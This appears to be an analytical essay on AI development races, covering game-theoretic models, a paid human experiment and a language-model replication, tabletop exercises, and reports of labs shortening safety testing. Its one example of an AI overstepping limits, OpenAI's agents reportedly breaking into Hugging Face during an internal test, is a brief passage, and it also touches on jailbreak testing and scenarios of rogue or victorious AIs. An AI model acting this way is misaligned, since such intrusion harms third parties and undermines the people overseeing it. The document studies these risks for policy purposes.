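Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect a race to be decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one and people know which steps lead to success. Much of the work on frontier models fits this description, since labs are scaling up and refining methods they already have, but the search for a wholly new method fits it much less well. By this reasoning, automating the engineering would make the race more decisive if a lab could predictably make progress by adding computing power and agents.

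Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed it had fallen far behind, and the United States built missiles fast. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But fear of being behind cannot explain why the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning in 1961 that its estimates were wrong.

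Another change that Emery-Xu and his co-authors make to the model matters more for research automation. They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause the disaster, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, as if nothing could go wrong until a team finished. When the loser's carelessness also matters, each team bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions. In the first row of the table, where nobody knows anyone's capability, counting both teams' precautions equally would halve the safety level each team chooses and raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent.

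This version fits the labs better because a lab that automates its research risks accidents all year, whatever its position in the race. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, for example, it made no difference to Hugging Face whether OpenAI was winning. But many accidents of this kind also hurt the lab itself through lawsuits, pauses and lost customers, which gives it a selfish reason to prevent them.

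A follower's behaviour depends on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that choose when to use a technology they do not yet know how to use safely. They find that a follower waits if it is not very capable or is only moderately hostile to the leader, but gambles on using the technology early if it is both capable and very hostile. In that second case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up, contrary to the usual idea that close races are the most dangerous.

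An example using the payoffs from Armstrong's model shows why. Suppose a follower will lose if it plays safe. If it cuts corners, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the leader wins the other 50 percent of the time. With an enmity of 0.9, accepting defeat is worth 0.1 and the gamble is worth 0.35. With an enmity of 0.2, accepting defeat is worth 0.8 and the gamble is worth 0.7. If the follower is so far behind that cutting corners would give it only a 2 percent chance of winning, the gamble isn't worth taking even at an enmity of 0.9.

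The lab to worry about may therefore be the one in third or fourth place, with good models and impatient investors. Whether any lab is that desperate depends on how bad losing would be for it. A company that could do well selling cheaper models has low enmity in this sense, however much its executives dislike their competitors.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can fail to make a race safer. For example, a lab might let AI agents run only small experiments, with a 1 percent chance of a serious accident, because handing them all its research would carry a 20 percent chance. If better monitoring halves the larger risk to 10 percent, and the lab finds that acceptable and hands over everything, its risk rises tenfold. Economists call this effect risk compensation. It does not arise if the lab was going to hand over everything anyway, because better monitoring then halves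 its risk.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that could hold without outside enforcement. The follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Each side keeps to the deal so that the other will too, but the leader has to be able to tell whether the follower has stopped pursuing the technology.

### When followers give up

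Since the 1980s, economists have also studied patent races, using models with no risk of disaster to predict how hard each firm will work. Firms in these models often work less hard than one might expect. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) showed that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner's behavior only in the first stage of the race, if at all.

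Research costs money, so a firm that can see it will lose saves money by quitting at once. The other firm then has no competitor and can proceed at whatever pace is cheapest.

How large a lead makes a rival quit depends on how soon each firm learns of the other's progress. In one model in Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, two firms can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and each learns of the other's progress one period late. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period. When the firms are level and near the finish, both take two steps per period. When the gap is a single step, the follower sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps, hoping to draw level before the leader notices. If the firms learned of each other's progress immediately, even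 the smallest lead would make the follower quit. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a follower stays in a race if it has some chance of taking the lead, which it has here because the leader learns of its progress late.

Unpredictable research also keeps followers in the race. In a second paper by Harris and Vickers, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro found the same in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987). Laboratory evidence is mixed. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the Harris and Vickers model and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind. In a later experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), players tried hardest when they were level, less hard when ahead and least when behind.

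For AI, these models suggest that pressure should be greatest when labs are close together and cannot see each other's work, which is roughly their situation now. A lab with a large and visible lead might relax. But a patent gives the winner of a race the exclusive right to an invention, while the second-best AI company can still earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Labs that are behind therefore have less reason to quit or to be desperate.

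The other difference is that automation may make research both faster and cheaper. In a patent race, fast research costs more than slow research, so a leader without a rival slows down. If automation lowers costs, even a monopolist would have reason to automate. Removing competition might then slow AI progress without slowing the automation of research.

### Whether there is a race to win

All of these models assume a prize for whoever finishes first, an assumption Scott Alexander disputes in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that nobody won the electricity race in a way that mattered to the balance of power between countries. Several inventors got rich from electricity, cars and computers, and today every developed country has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or it didn't, and a brief monopoly was enough to end a war. Alexander thinks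 AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has somewhat worse planes.

Alexander thinks coming second is tolerable if AI is an ordinary technology. He makes one exception, for an intelligence explosion that begins at a single threshold and makes a lead of months overwhelming. But he thinks nobody would then have time to correct the AI's faults between one version and the next, so the winner would probably lose control of it. For that reason, he thinks people who want to hurry should worry about safety most of all. He does allow that if somebody knew how to make such an AI safe, it would be good for that person to win.

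Alexander's argument against racing is stronger for countries than for companies. Ford and Benz did get rich, as he says, and that may be reason enough for a company to race. An AI lead could also matter much more than a lead in stealth bombers but much less than an overnight explosion. In the earlier two-lab example, the leader gained the equivalent of a year's progress at the old pace without crossing any threshold. Alexander's case depends on whether such a lead would let a company do lasting harm to its rivals or only sell more subscriptions.

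In the essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that someone who expects the race to end in disaster gains nothing by winning it, and may do best by moving slowly whatever the others do. If she is right, the two-lab game is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, because a lab would want to hold back even while its rival automates.

Whether that follows depends on how likely disaster is and how much an additional racer adds to the risk. Suppose a lab values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, and its rival is already automating. Each lab that automates has an independent chance d of causing a disaster. If both automate and neither causes one, they are equally likely to win. Staying out is then worth 0.5 × (1 − d) to the lab, and joining is worth 0.75 × (1 − d)².

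| Chance of disaster from each lab (d) | Value of staying out | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A lab that puts the risk above a third should stay out even though it expects its rival to continue, which supports Grace's objection. But if the lab's own entry added nothing to the danger, joining would be worth 0.75 × (1 − d) and would be the better choice at any risk short of certainty. Her objection therefore depends on q from the race argument, the amount by which one lab's restraint lowers the chance of disaster.

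Disagreement about the risk weakens her conclusion in practice. If ten labs make honest estimates of d and only some of the estimates are above a third, those labs leave and the rest keep racing. The people running frontier labs will then tend to be those who think the danger is small or that their own presence reduces it.

### Restraint that rivals cannot see

The race models mostly examine what teams know about each other's capabilities. With research automation, it also matters whether a lab can tell what its rivals are doing. Rivals can see a new AI model once a company sells it, but they can't directly see whether the company uses that model to design experiments or has removed a human reviewer. To learn whether a lab was holding back on automation, a rival would have to rely on the lab's own statements, departing staff and guesses from the pace of releases.

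Labs that choose repeatedly can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma if each holds back until it catches the other automating, and then automates for good. This is much harder when the race is likely to end soon. With the payoffs given earlier, a lab that cheats gets 4 a month instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and 1 instead of 3 from then on. If the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in any month, cheating leaves a lab worse off on average as long as the rival finds out within ten months. If the chance is 50 percent, the rival has to find out within one month. An approaching intelligence explosion would make restraint harder to sustain in the same way, because labs would expect less time to punish a cheat. It would also make cheating more valuable.

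Poor visibility causes a different problem in a stag hunt. Two labs that both want to hold back may each become less than 50 percent confident that the other will hold back, and then both automate out of caution. An inspector who could vouch for both would be enough to prevent this.

Openness can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. A restrained lab benefits from knowing that its rivals are also being restrained, but Armstrong's result shows that a race can become more dangerous when closely matched labs know exactly how capable the others are. The same figure can reveal both restraint and capability. If a lab reported that AI was doing 90 percent of its research without supervision, its rivals would learn that it was not holding back and also that it might soon pull ahead. An inspector could avoid part of this problem by confirming that a lab had kept to an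 agreed limit without publishing how far its models had advanced.

The models leave out other features of automated research. They assume that any gain in safety slows a lab down, although some human review saves more time than it takes. They treat a lab as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences, but its researchers, investors and executives may want different things. They also assume that each player works out the best response to the others, including how much risk to accept for a slightly better chance of winning. People facing such choices may not behave that way, so other researchers have used experimental results to fit evolutionary models, in which players copy whatever has worked for others.

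## What experiments and simulation games show

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race by having pairs play a simplified version for money. The players came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Of the 471 who signed up, 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44 percent were South African. Each earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

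### A race for two pounds

The rules were these:

1. Two strangers each run a company. In every round, both choose at the same moment between Safe and Unsafe development.
2. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half.
3. Each round pays 1 point each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe company gets 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.
4. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
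5. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If they are level, they split the prize.
6. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. The loser keeps its points and runs no risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the race with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The table shows the average winnings of players who make the same choice in every round, and how often people actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

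| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One always Unsafe, one always Safe | Unsafe choices by real players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 | 56% |

At 10 percent, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so recklessness doesn't leave them worse off. The trap that the race argument describes appears at 60 percent. Players can switch between rounds, but Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, at this level, both players choose Unsafe throughout in every stable outcome and earn 27 points each instead of 59. Real players were more careful than this calculation implies at 60 percent, but much less careful than it implies at 90 percent, where it favours starting with Safe.

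Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted fewer Unsafe choices at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later, because people were not behaving as their original model predicted, and found more Unsafe choices there. This result is fragile. It only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, which treats the two players in a pair as independent even though they react to each other. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version were South African, against 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and the pairing.

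### What predicted an Unsafe choice

The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last move. If a player who just chose Safe has a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next when the rival also chose Safe, the estimated chance rises to 65 percent when the rival chose Unsafe. Some of this difference may not be a response to the rival, because two players who both happen to be bold will each seem to be following the other. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being bolder than others throughout, gives 57 percent instead of 65, and the effect just misses statistical significance.

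If players do copy each other, one player's restraint also makes the other's more likely. That counts against the fourth premise of the race argument, that rivals will automate regardless of what any one lab does. But the players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, and labs can't see in such detail how far their rivals have automated.

People who opened with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later, which Fernández Domingos and Han call early behavioural momentum. Temperament could equally explain this. The researchers tried to measure temperament before the race by asking each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play. This supports the idea that a race can produce risky behaviour without unusually reckless people, although a single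 gamble is a crude measure of attitude to risk.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, the finding in the paper's title, is weaker than the evidence on copying. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis also includes the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because people who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

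The rules also give a player who is behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player with little hope of winning can collect the higher payment for Unsafe in every remaining round at almost no risk.

All these patterns come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after their original predictions had failed. They call the analyses exploratory and warn that the regressions do not isolate the effect of one move on the next. A new experiment would have to confirm the patterns.

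### Four strategies

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies:

- Always Safe chooses Safe in every round.
- Always Unsafe chooses Unsafe in every round.
- Conditionally Safe opens with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move.

The model follows a population of 100 players who sometimes compare their earnings with someone else's. If the other player's strategy earns d points more, they adopt it with probability

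1 / (1 + e^(−β·d))

where e is the mathematical constant and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. Players also switch strategy at random now and then.

When β is 2, so that even small differences in earnings matter, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent. The model then predicts that about 99, 98 and 2 percent of choices will be Unsafe, compared with 64, 56 and 56 percent in the experiment. The model comes closest to the data when β is 0.01 and random switching is more frequent. With β that low, players who see a strategy earning 50 points more than their own (half the prize) adopt it only 62 percent of the time. The model therefore fits better when success has little influence on what people do, so the fit is weak evidence that competition selected the strategies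 they used.

The model is more useful for explaining why some kinds of restraint fail. The Always Safe strategy is never stable, even at the highest risk. A rival can play Unsafe in the first round, then copy its opponent's Safe moves and win by half a step. In a nine-round race at 90 percent maximum risk, that rival has only a 10 percent chance of a setback. If a small lead were worth as much in AI as in the game, a lab that promised restraint whatever its rivals did would be open to the same move.

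At 90 percent, Conditionally Safe is stable because it never wins against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, and only the winner can face the setback. It falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. Losing would not protect it if the winner's recklessness caused a disaster that harmed everyone.

### What the experiment leaves open

Every player had a rival under the same competitive rules, and only the maximum risk varied, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some players may have chosen Unsafe because it paid more in every round whatever the rival did, or because they enjoyed the gamble. A comparison group with the same payments and risks, but racing against a fixed target instead of a rival, would help to separate these causes. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant but still suggest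 that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, which goes further than their design allows.

The setback also harms only the company that took the risk, whereas the race argument concerns harm that falls on everyone. It is hard to say how a shared risk would change behaviour. Selfish players might take more chances if others bore part of the harm, while players who cared about the others might take fewer.

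An anonymous volunteer playing for £2 is also not much like a company's board, which can take weeks over a decision and has to answer to investors, regulators and its own staff. Some of those pressures favour caution and others favour speed. The result is best taken as evidence of how people react to a visible rival in a short contest, not as an estimate of how often a lab would cut corners.

### The same race with language models

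Incentives alone did not determine how players behaved in the two-player race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the race to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models. The human players averaged 56 percent.

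The human players also differed widely from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The people used all eleven, while nearly every Claude player followed one of just two. According to the race argument, a lab's situation drives it to the same choice regardless of who runs it. The variety among the human players suggests that who runs a lab may matter too, at least where the incentives are no stronger than in this game.

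It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. This model was not one of the seven, which may have followed the race better. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game altered the choices when P stood for Safe but not when Q did, though the game was the same.

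Even the effect of falling behind depended on the wording of the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the figures were 50 percent when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and do not present the models as substitutes for people. The results are a reason to distrust any study of simulated AI races that reports only one model and one prompt.

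### Role-playing the race

Simulation games are much less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their settings more closely resemble the real world. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players act as states, such as the United States and China, and as developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules in 2019. Its facilitators drew their lessons from almost 200 hours of play across 43 games, held over nearly four years from September 2020.

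Several patterns recurred across the games. Racing made the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these proved hard to sustain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game. The agreements are the most interesting pattern for the race argument, because the volunteers in the two-player experiment could not negotiate. People playing rivals look for a way out of the race when the game lets them talk. However, their companies and countries are imaginary, so they risk little by making a promise.

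The evidence is what three lead facilitators learned from games they ran. They saw far more of the play than any outsider could, but they also knew what the exercise was meant to teach. An independent count of the agreements players reached, and of how many broke down, would be easier to evaluate.

The game also assumes that all the players are trying to develop radically transformative AI, so it can show how a race might unfold but not whether real labs would choose to enter one. Other exercises begin at an even later stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants acting as senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The scenario tests how a government might handle a crisis, but provides little evidence about how competition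 affects the labs beforehand.

A change in the starting assumptions can reverse the result. One session of AI Futures, another tabletop exercise, assumed that the US government was unusually competent and unusually worried about AI, and that it led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. A later session made China the unusually competent and worried government instead, and the AIs won easily. A participant in both sessions thought that China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games cannot establish that, and the outcome depended heavily on how much power the scenario gave the government that wanted to stop.

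## How competition has changed releases and safety testing

AI labs' release dates are public and easy to check, but the public record of how they test models before release is less complete. A company's reasons for choosing a date are harder to establish, because the accounts come mostly from unnamed employees and the companies often dispute them.

### Google's answer to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine. On February 6, 2023, Google announced a test launch of its own chatbot, Bard (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft, which had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI, planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT the next day, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*.

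Bard launched in March. People who had worked on it told The Information that legal reviews of new features could now take just a day, and that a feature that might once have taken three months to prepare took a week. The pace startled some staff and invigorated others.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has partly confirmed the story. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared, and that Google would probably have launched it "a few months down the line". Google had therefore held the chatbot back because of its faults and released it after a rival released one. But Bard launched three to four months after ChatGPT, which fits the timeline Pichai described, so his remark doesn't establish that it came out early. The faster reviews are better evidence that competition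 changed how Google worked, though some of the earlier delay may have been unnecessary at a company known for excessive caution.

### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI knew Google was about to announce new AI features and chose the date to draw attention away from them. According to one source, the safety teams got nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

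If that account is right, an executive who had previously given way to safety staff would not do so when a rival's event set the date. OpenAI denies the account and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

OpenAI has been more open about the short testing time than about the reason for it. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its safety tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. The article does not connect the date to Google. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, told the Post that a week had been enough, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. The team had rehearsed the tests and had agreed to launch an earlier version if the results were alarming.

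GPT-4o was initially judged safe to launch. Kahn and colleagues report that a safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's own limit for persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI blamed a flaw in the later tests, and outsiders cannot settle who was right. Launching a week later would have nearly doubled the testing period, but OpenAI would have lost the chance to upstage a conference.

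Competition for investors can also push a developer to release a model sooner, even when there is no rival launch to beat. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, while trying to raise up to $7 billion. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman overruled staff who thought the model was not ready, largely because he wanted to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely.

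### DeepSeek, and days instead of months

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and run. Altman called it impressive in a post on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Lab heads rarely admit so plainly that a competitor has changed their schedule. It is unclear which releases he meant. OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but it had already promised that model for around the end of the month.

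On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023, while testers had only days with the new model o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called this "reckless".

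The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) also names DeepSeek, but it is a brief second-hand account. In both accounts, competition is the sources' explanation for a general trend, which they don't tie to a specific event like Google's 2024 conference.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation suits some of the tests, since a lab can quickly run a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, its safety report on the two models, finds that o3 resists jailbreaks about as well as o1 did.

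Other dangers take longer to find. Testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Automation also does not remove the preparation that thorough testing can require. To learn how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers may first have to train a version of it on relevant data and bring in outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

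OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. If testers had only days with the model despite that gap of almost four months, OpenAI was probably still changing it until shortly before launch. The Financial Times also reported that testers often worked on unfinished versions. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the versions were nearly identical to the final ones. A lab competing with others wants its model to be as good as possible at release, so development can take up time that testers need even when the launch is not early.

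The following week OpenAI revised its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, a subject close to the one in dispute over GPT-4o. Under the new framework, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI thus acknowledges in its own policy that a competitor's conduct could lower its standards, though the conditions are meant to limit how far.

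In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google called the release experimental and published a report some weeks later. It may have run the tests before release, but outsiders had no way to check them while people were already using the model. Competition may explain the delay, since Google was trying to catch up and writing a report takes staff time, but this is an inference from the timing.

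### The code red over Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wrote that the company would put more people and computing power into improving ChatGPT and would delay other projects, including advertising. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days later, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

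The Verge's sources said that OpenAI had moved the launch forward from later in December to the 9th (Sun, 2025). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, disputed this, saying that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI had worked on the model for many months, and some customers had been testing it for several weeks.

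Both sides could be right about the model's history, since a company can bring forward the launch of a nearly finished model. They contradict each other only about the date. If customers had the model for several weeks, it existed before Altman's memo, and the code red could have brought the release forward by a few weeks at most. Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. The dispute over GPT-5.2's release date is much weaker evidence about testing than the accounts of GPT-4o.

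The memo is better evidence that a rival can change what a lab works on. OpenAI announced that it was moving staff and computing power in response to competition, and Simo described a code red as a way to decide what the company could put off.

Google's recovery suggests that a company can survive falling behind. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), Google had looked to be in trouble two years earlier, but by May 2026 it reported 900 million regular users of Gemini, more than twice as many as a year before. Google had a profitable search business and billions of existing users to support it. OpenAI, which was losing money in late 2025 and hoped to raise another $100 billion, had more to fear from a bad year.

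### How often the lead changes

By Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4 was the leading model for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader by June 2026. Since then, the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, and none has lasted 100 days.

*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, takes the figures as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. But Epoch AI counts models rather than companies, so the figures can include cases where a company's new model overtakes its own earlier one. The table uses Epoch AI's published scores and release dates to trace the leaders from the launch of GPT-5 onwards.

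| Leading model | Company | Release | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 7, 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
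| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | still leading in June |

By this measure, OpenAI led for all but 23 days of the period. Most of the changes came from OpenAI replacing its own models with better ones, which a company with no rivals would also do.

Rivals were close behind, however. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, and it scored only 0.3 points lower. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro. These differences are well within the index's margin of error, so OpenAI may have had to keep releasing models to hold a very uncertain lead. The count is consistent with intense rivalry, but it doesn't show how much later the same models would have come out without that rivalry.

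Faster technical progress would also shorten each model's time on top. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. The faster pace could roughly halve the time between leaders even if competition hadn't changed. It doesn't explain the whole fall from GPT-4's 352 days on top, but GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it was released. But competition may itself have brought the money and effort that sped up progress.

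Research on testing is less quantitative. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using their governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its ethics reviews but they lose influence over decisions. This can happen when shorter development cycles leave reviewers too little time, or when reviewers can advise but cannot stop a launch. If the sources are right, both happened with GPT-4o.

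Frimpong's method can find such patterns, but it can't estimate how much competition contributes to them. He chose the four companies because they all face strong competition, so he has no company facing less competition to compare them with. A stronger study would record how long labs tested many models, and compare launches close to a rival's event with other launches by the same lab. It would also need to account for how new each model was, since a small update to a well-understood model needs less testing than GPT-4 did. The testing times for GPT-4o and o3 became public through leaks, so a complete record would be hard to assemble.

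### When competition rewards safety

Customers may leave a company whose products embarrass it, so a company that expects a backlash has a commercial reason to test more. Goldman describes the backlash after Google's early AI products produced inaccurate historical images and advised people to eat glue and rocks. The reason to test is strongest for faults that users will notice within days, and weak for a rare disaster or a model that gives dangerous help to a few people who don't want to complain.

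Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks competition can also spread responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts such a practice and market forces push the others to copy it. His main example is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, but considers the Race to the Top a powerful way to counteract it.

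If he is right, a lab loses less by holding back than the race argument assumes, because better staff and more loyal customers make up for part of the loss. The evidence is mostly his own account of conversations that his company won. His claim is still plausible, because a few researchers are very valuable to every lab and many of them care about safety.

Amodei thinks a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but he acknowledges that leading also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he does not think getting everyone to match them sooner is worth having less time before superintelligence. He also points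 to Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not leading. If a company could improve its rivals' practices from behind, it would need some other reason to lead.

Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the hiring story. Candidates want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, so they may name a safety practice that had little to do with their choice. Rivals would then copy the practice for the wrong reason, though he expects the effect to be good in most cases.

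The disagreement depends mainly on how good the copied practices are. Better security or a useful test may be worth some acceleration if it prevents a serious accident, but a published policy that changes nothing inside the lab is not. Recruits and customers can reward only what they know about, which favours practices that a company can announce. Two months after GPT-4o's launch, they learned how little time OpenAI's staff had spent testing it, and only because some of those staff talked to a newspaper.

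### From public releases to internal research

Much of the pressure over the releases of Bard and GPT-4o came from public attention. When a lab automates more of its research, it has no launch to schedule and no press coverage to compete for. It also cannot see how much its rivals have automated, so it feels competitive pressure mainly through the models they release.

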